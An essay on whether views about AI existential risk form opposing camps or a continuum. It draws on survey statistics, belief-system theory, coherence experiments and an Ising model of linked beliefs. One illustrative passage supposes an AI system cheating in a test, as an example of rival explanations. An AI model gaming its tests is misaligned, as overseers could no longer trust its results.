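Latent profile analysis uses the full answers, but it can also find groups where none exist. *Analysis of the 24-Hour Activity Cycle* (2023) lists four versions of the model, two of which allow no correlation between answers within a group. If people vary along a single continuum, those two versions have to divide it into groups, such as low, medium and high worry, because they can reproduce the correlations only through differences between groups. Profiles that are high or low on everything are a warning sign that this may have happened. *New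 methods for new data?* (2023), a French overview of methods for personnel research, built profiles from workers' commitment to three targets, and the result suggested a general tendency to be committed whatever the target.

### Tests that look at shape

The dip test checks whether a set of answers has more than one peak. It takes the cumulative curve of the answers, which gives the share of people at or below each value, and finds the closest cumulative curve that a distribution with one peak could have. The "dip" is the largest vertical distance between the two curves. Researchers compare it with the dips of random samples from a flat distribution. If the real dip is larger than nearly all of these, a single peak is implausible.

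Mixture comparison fits one normal distribution to the answers, then a mixture of two, then three, and chooses between them with a score such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The number of distributions in the best-scoring model may not be the number of camps, because two normal distributions often fit a single lopsided hump better than one does.

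Conversely, a chart of P(doom) alone could miss real camps that differ moderately on many questions. Two equally large groups with the same spread produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. In the six-question example, the averages are exactly two standard deviations apart on each question, so each set of answers has a single flat-topped peak. The camps become visible only in the totals, where their averages are nearly five standard deviations apart.

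Taxometric methods were designed to distinguish separate groups from a continuum, and they use several questions at once. One method sorts people by their answer to one question, cuts the list into slices and calculates the covariance of two other answers within each slice. If there are two camps, slices near either end contain almost entirely one camp, so the other two answers are nearly unrelated there. Slices in the middle contain both camps, so the covariance is higher. In the example with two camps, the covariance is about 0.07 among people who answered +2 and 1 among people who answered 0. In the continuous population, it is 0.5 in every slice.

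This requires a large sample. Dividing Field's 111 respondents into ten groups would leave about 11 in each, too few to estimate a covariance precisely.

### How sampling can manufacture camps

Suppose people's log-odds of catastrophe follow a single normal distribution, and an organiser invites only the top and bottom tenths. The two groups' averages will be 3.5 standard deviations apart, and the lowest person in the top group will be almost 2.6 standard deviations above the highest person in the bottom group. Any of the tests above would indicate two camps, even though the population is a continuum.

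Selection also strengthens correlations. If two cruxes each have a correlation of 0.5 with the risk estimate and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.25 in the whole population and 0.52 among the people invited. Selection therefore makes a modest tendency for the answers to go together look like a bundle.

The 2023 study selected people from roughly the two ends of the range, with cut-offs of about 1% and 10%. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the lower quartile was 1%, according to Hanania, and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, which leaves roughly a quarter of AI researchers between the two cut-offs. The comparison is loose because the questions differed, but it suggests that the study left out a large part of the range.

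Selection doesn't fully explain the differences between the 2023 groups. Their forecasts of very fast economic growth didn't overlap, even though the organisers hadn't chosen them for their views on growth. If two groups of 11 came from the top and bottom tenths of risk estimates, answers to a second question would need a correlation of about 0.7 with those estimates to have an even chance of separating the groups completely. So views on growth and risk are probably strongly correlated. That could still be true along a single continuum, and growth was only one of 37 questions, so it may stand out partly by luck.

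Combining samples can create a false gap too. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023, while the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a median near 50%. A chart that pooled equal numbers from each group might well have two humps, but the second would come from the choice of whom to survey.

### The shape of researchers' estimates

The AI Impacts surveys are a better place to look for camps, because AI Impacts did not choose people for their opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the spread of answers to three versions of the extinction question asked in 2023. The last column shows the distance between the lower and upper quartiles.

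| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

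*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first wording run from 0% to 70%. The mean, 16.2%, is about three times the median, so most answers are low and a long tail of higher ones pulls the average up. The standard deviation is 23 points. With the same mean, it would have been 37 if everyone had answered either 0% or 100%.

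This looks more like a single skewed peak than two camps, but the scale matters because a distribution with one peak in log-odds can have two in percentages. The quartiles in December 2024 were 1%, 10% and 25%, so in percentages the upper quartile is further from the median. In log-odds the quartiles are −4.6, −2.2 and −1.1, so the lower quartile is further away and the longer tail is towards very low risk. Hanania also describes a 2022 chart in which experts' estimates are spread roughly evenly between 0.1% and 100% on a logarithmic scale. That would be a continuum with hardly any peak, although he was reading the chart by eye.

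Rounding makes such charts hard to interpret. Those three quartiles are all round numbers, and people probably favour answers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. In log-odds, 1% and 5% are 1.7 units apart, while 5% and 10% are 0.7 apart. If few people answer 2% or 3%, a log-odds chart will show a gap there that doesn't reflect separate camps. A cluster at 50% may also include people who mean only that they have no idea.

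Statistical tests can produce the same error. In *Zero Replacement and Latent Profiles in Short Media Diaries* (2026), a study of how people spend their time on media, a more flexible latent profile model got a better BIC than the model the researchers preferred, but only because it gave a separate profile to the identical values of people who had recorded nothing. A group of people who all answer exactly 5% could just as easily be classified as a "camp". To guard against this, an analyst could simulate a smooth distribution of opinions with one peak, round the values the way respondents do, and measure how often the test wrongly finds two peaks.

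Answers of exactly 0% cause a further problem, because their log-odds are minus infinity. Analysts have to leave these answers out or replace them with a small positive number. Kauk's chart puts everyone at or below 0.1% at the bottom of the axis, which is reasonable for a chart but would create an artificial cluster in a test.

The 2022 tournament had the same difficulty, because seven forecasters answered exactly zero. One reader calculated from the published forecasts that, without those seven, the middle 90% of estimates from experts and superforecasters ran from less than one in a million to 37%. That range spans more than 13 units of log-odds, while the medians of the AI experts and the superforecasters were only 2.1 units apart. A forecaster's group was therefore a fairly poor predictor of their estimate.

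No published analysis of either the AI Impacts surveys or the tournament appears to report a test for two peaks. Kauk ran a formal test on the 2023 answers, but it compared their spread with the spread of answers from 241 language models. The raw survey data are public, so anyone could test them for two peaks.

### Hopes and fears in the same person

Other answers in the 2023 survey are also evidence against two separate camps. AI Impacts asked researchers to divide 100% probability among outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Of the respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concludes that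 respondents' views are too complex to place on a single scale from optimism to pessimism.

Researchers' views had a single peak even on the pace of AI development, where public debate is split between people who want a pause and people who want to speed up. AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The most common answer, from 30%, was a little slower than now. Another 27% preferred the current speed, and 23% preferred a little faster. Fewer chose the extremes, with 16% preferring much faster progress and 5% much slower.

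The clearest sign of a distinct group comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports that 11% of machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 were certain that human-level AI would be good for humanity. Some of them may have rounded a small probability of a neutral or bad outcome down to zero.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, with 339 experts. On many questions, the experts gave a range as well as a best guess, so each person's uncertainty could be compared with the disagreement between people. Disagreement accounted for 51% of the total variation, and individual uncertainty for the other 49%.

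A typical forecaster's uncertainty about her own answer is about as large as the spread of best guesses across the panel. If both follow normal distributions, the best guesses of two random forecasters differ on average by 1.15 times the standard deviation of one forecaster's own uncertainty, so each usually regards the other's answer as quite possible. If the panel consisted of two confident camps, nearly all the variation would lie between people. The split doesn't rule out camps, because two clusters of uncertain people could produce the same percentages, but it makes a clash between two confident sides unlikely on these questions, which were mostly about AI's abilities and adoption rather than extinction.

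The experts still disagree widely. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter gave it less than 30%, and the rest were in between. Professional background explained little of this disagreement, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar forecasts and the differences were rarely statistically significant.

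In mid-2026 the panel turned to catastrophic risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the threshold of killing a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The Institute's summary of this round gives medians, which can't show whether the estimates clustered around one value or two.

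### Other kinds of expert

Bundled opinions are common in other fields. In *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2013) surveyed 931 philosophers on 30 questions and found that a few underlying factors predicted much of the variation in their views. The questions covered very different parts of philosophy, so answers can be correlated even when their subjects seem far apart. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) extended the survey to 100 questions and again found correlations between philosophers' views.

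Political experts' opinions are closer to the pattern in AI. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a factor analysis of forecasters' opinions in which one dimension ran from optimists to pessimists. Economists seem less divided than their public arguments suggest. Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl (2013) found broad agreement in the answers of a panel of leading American economists, with little sign of separate liberal and conservative camps.

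Factor analysis describes people by their positions on scales whether or not they form camps, so the results for philosophers and political experts are not evidence of a continuum. In the philosophers' survey, Bourget and Chalmers also asked respondents to guess how opinion in their profession was distributed, and the guesses were quite inaccurate. AI researchers' impressions of their own field may be no more accurate, especially if they mostly hear from the colleagues with the strongest views.

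## What holds a belief system together

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes held together by "some form of constraint or functional interdependence". He distinguished two kinds of constraint.

Static constraint is how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others at a given moment. In the America Converse studied, someone who opposed expanding Social Security probably also opposed a sharply progressive income tax. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a person who changes her mind about one thing will have to change her mind about another. A survey taken once can measure only the static kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional questions came closer to measuring the dynamic kind, because forecasters had to say how learning the answer to a question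 would change their estimate of the risk.

Two beliefs can be correlated across people even if changing one does little to change the other. People who expect human-level AI soon are often also worried about alignment. But when the *AI 2027* team moved their expected dates several years later, they still thought solving alignment was extremely important.

### Where constraint comes from

Converse thought that constraint was less logical than psychological, and less psychological than social.

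Logic rules out some combinations of beliefs. Nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, tax less and improve its budget balance. Someone who is certain that people will always switch off a misbehaving AI system in time can't expect such a system to permanently seize power. But logic constrains only people who consider the beliefs together. American adults who wanted more welfare services tended to be the ones who insisted most on lower taxes. Converse also describes an experiment in which William McGuire scattered the steps of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students. When they answered it again a week later, their answers were more consistent, although nobody had pointed out the connections. Thinking about a subject may therefore be enough to make someone's beliefs about it more consistent, and people who work on AI risk think about it a great deal.

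The psychological source is a general premise, which Converse calls a "crowning posture", that seems to imply many specific opinions but doesn't strictly imply them. His example is the social Darwinist's belief in the survival of the fittest. In AI, the premise might be that greater intelligence nearly always wins. Someone who believes this may expect AI to speed up research enormously and to outwit anyone who tries to contain it. Neither conclusion strictly follows, because research can stall for lack of experimental results, and a brilliant system may have no way out of a well-guarded computer. Converse points out that very different combinations of beliefs can feel logical to the people who hold them. The Shakers, a celibate religious community, dressed plainly and withdrew from the world but were enthusiastic about labour-saving inventions, which surprises visitors who expect them to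 resemble the Amish.

One of two social sources of correlation between beliefs is that people in similar positions have similar interests and information. Employees of AI companies see new systems early and earn their living from them, which could give them both short timelines and confidence about alignment. Those two beliefs would then correlate because of the job, even if neither supported the other.

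The other social source is diffusion. Only a few people work out a wide-ranging belief system, and everyone else receives it as a package. People also learn "what goes with what" more easily than they learn why. Converse expected most Americans to know that communists were atheists, but doubted that even a quarter would try to explain the connection. Logic alone does little to justify a link between short timelines and pessimism about alignment, but diffusion could explain it. A reader who finds both views in the same scenario may adopt both without working out whether one supports the other.

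### Politicians and the public

To measure constraint, Converse compared the opinions of candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with those of a national sample from the same year. The table shows the average correlations, ignoring their signs.

| Correlation between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
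| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The candidates' opinions on domestic issues were linked to their opinions on foreign policy slightly more closely than the public's opinions on domestic issues were linked to each other. Some links also ran in opposite directions in the two groups. Candidates who supported federal aid to schools tended to favour American involvement abroad, but members of the public who supported it were slightly more likely to be isolationists.

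Converse attributed the difference to information and interest rather than to holding office. Among members of the public with settled opinions on both issues in a pair, the correlations were closer to the candidates'.

The theory predicts that beliefs about AI will be tightly bundled among people who work on AI risk and loosely bundled among everyone else, which may include many AI researchers. Someone who spends her career on image compression has little reason to connect takeoff speed with the competence of regulators. The links that Field found among AI experts, most of whom were not safety researchers, start at only 0.25, close to the average for Converse's public on domestic issues. However, some of the links are stronger, and the two studies used different coefficients.

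### Unusual combinations and noisy answers

People's beliefs can be closely connected even when the correlations between them are low. If half the population sees one belief as a reason for another and the other half sees it as a reason against, the correlation can be zero even though everyone is coherent. Converse replied that people with unusual but coherent views should at least give the same answers later. When interviewers returned after about two years, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side on a typical issue, compared with the 10 expected by chance. He estimated from voting records, not repeat interviews, that 18 in 20 members of Congress would do so.

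This reply works less well for experts. Robin Hanson, who expects explosive economic growth without an intelligence explosion, would probably give the same unusual answers two years later. A survey with many respondents like him would show weak correlations even if all of them had thought carefully about how their beliefs fit together.

A second objection is that the answers are noisy. People misread questions or choose between vague options almost at random, which weakens every correlation. Let reliability be the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences of opinion. If two questions have the same reliability, then

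observed correlation = true correlation × reliability

Suppose the public's opinions on domestic issues were as closely linked as the candidates', with a correlation of 0.53. If the survey questions had a reliability of 0.43, measurement error alone would reduce the observed correlation to the 0.23 that Converse found. Averaging several questions on each topic cancels much of this error. With five equally good questions per topic, the reliability would rise to 0.79 and the observed correlation to 0.42. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) used multiple measures in this way to gauge how stable and constrained people's preferences are.

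Converse had anticipated the objection. He found that people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the standard questions on it. If the questions were simply bad, these people should have struggled with them too, so this is good evidence that interest matters. His finding about people with settled opinions is weaker, because he identified them partly by the stability of their answers. That would select people with less noisy answers, and those answers would correlate more strongly even if the beliefs behind them were no more tightly linked than anyone else's.

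### Average correlations over time

In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) used correlations to test whether Americans' opinions became more closely linked between 1972 and 2004. The correlations between people's views on individual issues and their party or ideology rose substantially, but the correlations between pairs of issues barely changed and remained low.

They concluded that the parties had moved apart, which made it easier for people to find the one that matched their opinions. Most voters' views on one issue still poorly predicted their views on another. But both kinds of correlation grew faster among politically sophisticated and wealthier voters, which fits Converse's claim that constraint depends on information.

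An average correlation describes a population, though, and can't show how any one person's beliefs are connected. It also weights all beliefs equally, whereas Converse thought some were more central than others. When two beliefs conflict, he considered the one a person keeps to be the more central. For example, if a voter's party reverses its position on a policy she supports, she may change her mind about the policy or about the party.

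### Finding the centre of a network

Andrei Boutyline and Stephen Vaisey developed a way to look for the central belief using a single survey (Boutyline 2017, *Theories and Methods for a Cognitive Macro-Sociology of Culture*). Every belief is a point in a network, and the distance between two beliefs with a correlation of r is 1/r², so strongly correlated beliefs are close together. For example, suppose two policy opinions have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with ideological identity (how liberal or conservative people consider themselves). The direct distance between the opinions is 16, but the route through identity is only 4 + 4 = 8. A belief's centrality is the share of all pairs of other beliefs whose shortest route passes through it.

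Boutyline and Vaisey applied this to 40 beliefs from an American election survey in 2000. Ideological identity had a centrality of 0.35, and the next highest, for opinions about limited government, was 0.12. Three questions about how to raise children, which the linguist George Lakoff's theory places at the root of political belief, had a combined centrality of only 0.07. Ideological identity also came first in all 1,000 random resamples of the respondents. The 44 demographic groups they compared differed in how organised their beliefs were, but hardly at all in which beliefs were central, apart from tentative signs that religious identity was central for a few.

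To prove that the method identifies where a belief system started, Boutyline and Vaisey assume that every belief descends from one original belief, with independent errors at each step, and that people never revise their beliefs afterwards. Without these assumptions, the method can't identify the starting point, since correlations have no direction and a belief can also be central because it came last.

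Suppose people form ten opinions separately, with a correlation of only 0.1 between any two, and then choose a political label by averaging them. The label will have a correlation of about 0.44 with each opinion. If distance is one divided by the squared correlation, two opinions are 100 apart directly but only about 10.5 apart through the label. The label is therefore on every shortest route between opinions and has the maximum centrality of 1, even though it caused none of them. In a network of beliefs about AI, a person's overall risk estimate would probably be central for the same reason, because it sums up her other answers.

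Chen, Speer and colleagues (2025), in *A “broken egg” of US political beliefs*, argue that this kind of network represents left–right divisions poorly. They recommend response-item networks, which place beliefs in an ideological space.

### What the public thinks of AI

The largest test of whether attitudes to AI belong to wider belief systems comes from the World Values Survey. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, analyses provisional data from 40,960 people in 24 country samples. Interviewers asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 people who chose one, a weighted 57% said good. Another 4,730 said they had never heard of AI.

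Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position. They left the AI question out of the sorting so that the profiles would not separate AI's supporters from its critics by design. The share of people with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1% among "religious social traditionalists" to 62.2% among "secular private-choice individualists". Three other religious profiles were above 60%, while the most cosmopolitan secular profile was at 54.1%, so religious people were not consistently more negative.

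The profiles accounted for 0.70% of the variation in people's answers to the AI question. Converse defined constraint as success in prediction, so there was almost none here. Someone who guessed that every respondent had a favourable view would be right 57% of the time. Knowing everyone's profile would change the best guess only for the religious social traditionalists, and would improve the overall success rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Noise can't explain a result this weak, because even if half the variation were noise, the profiles would account for only about 1.4% of the rest.

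Specific answers predicted attitudes to AI better than whole profiles did. Flanders and Nungsari trained a model on 287 other survey items. Given one person with a favourable view of AI and one with an unfavourable view, the model picked out the favourable one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The strongest predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better or worse. This question was among the ten most useful predictors in at least some of the models for every country.

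Optimism about science may therefore be one of Converse's general premises, but it doesn't have the same effect everywhere. The group made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco had the most favourable views of AI, at 66%, but the least optimism about science. Within that group, optimism about science had no clear relationship with attitudes to AI.

Other reasonable choices in the analysis change the exact profiles and put many people in different groups. But when Flanders and Nungsari rebuilt the profiles with equal numbers of people from each country, the new profiles still accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

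These results support half of Converse's prediction, that the public's attitudes to AI are only loosely connected to their other beliefs. They are much weaker evidence about AI risk, because the question was not about catastrophe. Someone can think AI is good for humanity overall and still see a 5% chance of disaster, as many AI researchers do. The study also included only one question about whether AI is good or bad, so it can't show whether members of the public who expect fast progress tend to think AI is hard to control.

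### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Loosely connected attitudes can become more closely linked once political parties take sides. Converse noticed that politicians often pick out some aspect of a new issue that suits their outlook, and their opponents then drift to the other side. The resulting split may be hard to predict by logic but comes to seem natural. When he was writing, Britain's Conservatives officially supported joining the European Common Market and Labour's leaders opposed it, although people had often predicted the reverse. Similarly, a party that favours business might oppose restrictions on AI companies, or it might support the restrictions because it also values tradition and social order.

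Politics already had some connection with opinions about AI in Germany in June 2023. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people that covered voting intentions, support for regulation and fear that AI will become uncontrollable. It found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political orientation and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. People who saw AI mainly as a risk also had more ideologically structured beliefs than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. The study used a network with arrows, but the researchers had ruled out any arrow from opinions about AI to political orientation, so the arrows are not evidence that politics came first.

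That survey lasted three days, so it can't show whether opinion has become more partisan since. The World Values Survey interviews began in 2024 and 2025, but Flanders and Nungsari left party codes out of their main model. Finding out whether AI has become a party issue would require asking the same questions repeatedly over time.

Even a growing gap between parties would not necessarily mean that people's beliefs about AI had become more closely related. Opinions can line up with party while remaining almost unrelated to one another, as Baldassarri and Gelman found for older issues. Researchers would also have to check whether, among supporters of the same party, people who expect rapid progress are more likely to doubt that anyone can control it.

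## How pressure for consistency can split opinion in two

People can develop a matching set of beliefs by revising each belief to fit the others, without copying the set from a party or friends. Psychologists have observed this in the laboratory within an hour. Some have built a mathematical model in which these revisions, if strong enough, divide people into two opposed groups even though everyone has the same evidence.

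### Six arguments about a libel case

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to judge an invented lawsuit. Jack Smith, an investor, posts a negative message about a software company, Quest, on an internet bulletin board. Quest's share price collapses, and the company goes bankrupt and sues him for libel. The two sides disagree about six points, including whether the message caused the collapse, whether Smith acted out of spite, whether the law should regulate speech on the internet, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

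Before the students heard about the case, they rated their agreement with statements similar to its arguments, but about unrelated people and companies, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. In the first experiment, 26 students decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, excluding six who changed sides partway through. Three-quarters chose one of the top two levels on a five-point confidence scale, although the near-even split suggests that the case could reasonably have gone either way.

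At first, students' opinions on different points were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06 between two points. After the verdict the average was 0.42, which lies between Converse's figures on domestic issues for the American public and for congressional candidates. If opinion on each point varies as much as before, this rise makes the variance of people's average positions about 2.4 times as large.

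The ratings moved moderately. On average, students who decided for Quest went from 0.37 in its favour to 1.42, and those who decided for Smith went from −0.20 to −1.56. Opinions of the two analogies changed more strikingly. Beforehand, most students mildly agreed both that the internet was like a newspaper and that it was like a telephone system. By the end, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.65, so students who liked one analogy usually rejected the other.

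The students might have decided first and found reasons afterwards. To check, Holyoak and Simon told some of them to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and had them rate the arguments in the meantime. These ratings had already shifted, and they hardly moved after the verdict. But the researchers had just asked these students which way they were leaning, and answering may have felt like making a decision. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, therefore had half of another 50 students rate the arguments before stating a leaning. Ratings shifted while students were still waiting to decide. In further experiments, ratings shifted even when students only had to memorise or understand the case. Someone who reads a long essay on AI risk might likewise begin fitting her beliefs together before she has taken a side.

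### Changing one fact

These correlations cannot show that a change in one belief causes a change in another. For their third experiment, Holyoak and Simon wrote two versions of Smith's past. In one he had offered companies constructive criticism, and in the other he had harmed and libelled them. His past bears most directly on his motive, but it also had a large effect on the verdict. Of the students who read about the bad Smith, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read about the good one. The two groups' opinions on the remaining points also diverged, in the direction that fitted the verdict.

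Part of this may be sound reasoning, since a man who has libelled companies before is more likely to have written an unfounded message this time. But his character has no bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper or whether the law should regulate speech, so those two points are a better test of pressure for consistency. Ratings of both moved in the predicted direction, but the final differences between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12 and 0.28). Simon and colleagues later wrote that the manipulation had shifted all the other inferences, which is more than these two results support.

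The same students then judged a dispute over bonuses at another internet company. Their views on whether its employees deserved credit for its profits differed slightly depending on which description of Smith's character they had read, which suggests that the description also influenced opinions beyond the first case. But this difference was barely statistically significant, and their verdicts in the second case did not differ reliably.

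General beliefs can shift too. In *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, Read, Snow and Simon (2003) asked 334 people to judge an invented murder case. People who convicted the defendant came to find the evidence against him more convincing. They also became more confident in general claims that supported a conviction, such as that witnesses accurately identify people they have seen once or twice before. Those who acquitted him moved the other way. But when 183 other people predicted whether a couple would marry, only their interpretations of the facts shifted, not their general beliefs.

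In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (2004), the same three researchers assigned people a verdict, which strongly affected how they rated the evidence. Because the verdict was assigned, it could not have resulted from their reading of the evidence, so it must have influenced that reading. A job that requires someone to argue that AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, might affect their other beliefs in a similar way.

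The participants in these experiments were students and internet volunteers with no stake in the outcome. AI researchers have years to think, can look for new evidence and don't have to reach a verdict. The experiments therefore show that pressure for consistency exists, but not how much it contributes to the bundles of beliefs about AI.

### Explanatory coherence

Psychologists have long suspected that people try to make their beliefs fit together. *Structural Dynamics of Cognition* (Simon and Holyoak, 2002) reviews the older theories of "cognitive consistency", which started promisingly but never yielded a general account of how people form attitudes and make decisions. Most of those theories covered only two or three beliefs. Computer models of constraint satisfaction later made it possible to study many beliefs at once.

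A constraint is a condition that a solution should meet. Edge's *Constraint Satisfaction* gives the example of a bedroom with a headboard so rickety that it has to lean against a wall. The other furniture has its own requirements, and often only a few arrangements satisfy them all, so the position of one piece can largely determine where the others go.

The philosopher Paul Thagard applied this idea to explanations. In his theory of explanatory coherence, two claims support each other if one helps to explain the other. They conflict if they contradict each other or offer rival explanations of the same fact. Observations have some credibility of their own, but a person may still reject one that fits badly with everything else. Thagard's computer program, ECHO, gives each claim a score for how acceptable it is. Each claim raises the scores of claims it supports and lowers the scores of those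 it conflicts with, and the program keeps adjusting the scores until they settle. The links work in both directions, so a conclusion can change how credible its own evidence seems.

For example, suppose an AI system cheats in a test. One explanation is that the system was pursuing a goal of its own, and a rival explanation is that it stumbled on a loophole. The first fits the general view that training produces goal-directed systems. The second fits the view that AI systems are tools, which contradicts the first view. That makes six constraints:

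- The cheating supports each of the two explanations.
- Each explanation supports the general view that it fits.
- The two explanations conflict, and so do the two views.

A person satisfies a supporting link by accepting both claims or rejecting both, and a conflict by accepting only one. If all six constraints count equally, someone who accepts that the system cheated can satisfy five of them in two ways. She can accept the goal explanation and the view that AI systems have goals, or the loophole explanation and the view that they are tools. If she combines the goal explanation with the "tool" view, she satisfies only three. Two people can therefore agree about what happened and still settle on opposite sets of beliefs, and both will see the incident as support for their own.

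### Beliefs as a network of magnets

Dalege, Borsboom and Van Harreveld (2016), in *Toward a formalized account of attitudes*, turned this kind of mutual influence into a statistical model. They describe an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviours that affect one another, as when the belief that snakes are dangerous makes people afraid of them. The mathematics comes from the Ising model in physics, in which each atom of a magnet points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. If each belief x is either +1 or −1, the probability of a particular combination of beliefs is

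P(x) ∝ exp(Σ tᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

where the second sum includes each pair of beliefs once. With the four cruxes as the beliefs, the terms have these meanings:

- xᵢ is a person's answer on crux i. The worried answers, which count as +1, are that takeoff will be fast, that alignment is hard, that AI systems will pursue goals and that institutions will fail. The unworried answers count as −1.
- tᵢ is her inclination on that crux apart from her other beliefs. It is positive if the evidence on that question alone points towards the worried answer.
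- wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between two cruxes. It is positive if a worried answer on one supports a worried answer on the other, and zero if neither affects the other.
- exp turns the total into a relative probability. Dividing by the sum for all 16 combinations makes the probabilities add up to one.

The second sum is a weighted count of satisfied constraints minus unsatisfied ones, so coherent combinations are more probable. The model also gives the log-odds of a worried answer on any one crux if the other three answers stay fixed:

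2(tᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ)

Suppose every t is zero and every w is 0.5. Someone who gives worried answers on three cruxes then has a 95% chance of giving a worried answer on the fourth (log-odds of 3). If she is worried on only two of the three, the chance is 73% (log-odds of 1).

The table shows how many worried answers people give at three strengths of link, with no inclination either way.

| Worried answers | w = 0 | w = 0.27 | w = 0.5 |
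|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 23% | 40% |
| 1 | 25% | 19% | 8% |
| 2 | 38% | 16% | 4% |
| 3 | 25% | 19% | 8% |
| 4 | 6% | 23% | 40% |

In each column, half the people give the worried answer on each crux. Without links, the most common result is an even mix of worried and unworried answers. With strong links, 80% of people give the same kind of answer on all four cruxes, so the distribution peaks at both ends.

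### Two stable states

The model is easier to analyse if every belief responds to the average of the others, an approximation that physicists call mean-field. Let m be the average belief, from −1 to +1, K the total strength of the links to any one belief, and h an outside push, such as new evidence, that is the same for every belief. In the Ising model, a belief under a total push of u has an average value of tanh(u), so

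m = tanh(Km + h)

The chance of a worried answer is (1 + m)/2. With four cruxes, each belief is linked to the other three, so K is about 0.8 when each link has a strength of 0.27 and 1.5 when each has a strength of 0.5.

If the evidence favours neither side, h = 0. At K = 0.8 the only solution is then m = 0, and any slight lean towards worry shrinks towards zero. Putting m = 0.1 into the right-hand side gives 0.08, and putting that in gives 0.06. At K = 1.5 the same lean grows to 0.15, 0.22, 0.32 and so on, until it levels off at 0.86, where the chance of a worried answer on each crux is 93%. A slight lean the other way ends at −0.86, where that chance is 7%. m = 0 still solves the equation, but the smallest disturbance moves m away from it to one of these two values.

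The change comes at K = 1. Above that value, the curve tanh(Km) is steeper at zero than the line m, so it crosses the line at two more points. The condition for two peaks in a chart of percentages had the same form, but those peaks came only from the choice of scale, whereas in the Ising model the beliefs themselves move away from the middle.

The mean-field version makes this threshold look sharper than it is for four beliefs. In the table, the K = 0.8 column already dips slightly in the middle. With only four beliefs, a person could also drift from one side to the other by chance, which is very unlikely with many beliefs.

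### Why a small push can come to matter

Suppose K is 1.5 and an unworried person gradually receives evidence that raises h. She changes her answers only a little until h reaches about 0.21, and then changes nearly all of them. The next table gives the chance of a worried answer on each crux, depending on whether a person started out worried or unworried.

| Evidence, h | Started unworried | Started worried |
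|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | 4% | 4% |
| −0.20 | 4% | 82% |
| −0.10 | 5% | 90% |
| 0 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 18% | 96% |
| 0.22 | 96% | 96% |

Solving the equation for h gives h = artanh(m) − Km, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The unworried state can last only until h reaches its highest value for negative m, which happens where K(1 − m²) = 1. For K = 1.5, this tipping point is at m = −0.58 and h = 0.21. Beyond it, the only solution is near m = +0.92, so the chance of a worried answer jumps from 21% to 96%.

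If the evidence then weakens, she stays worried until h falls below −0.21, rather than changing back at the same point. This lag, called hysteresis, means that people's opinions depend on their past as well as on the evidence. At h = 0.10, two people with identical evidence can have a 10% and a 95% chance of giving a worried answer, only because they started on different sides.

The evidence at the tipping point is quite weak. An h of 0.21 would move each belief from 50% to only about 60% if the beliefs weren't linked. Stronger links make people harder to move. At K = 2, tipping them takes evidence that would move an unlinked belief from 50% to 74%, and at K = 3, from 50% to 93%.

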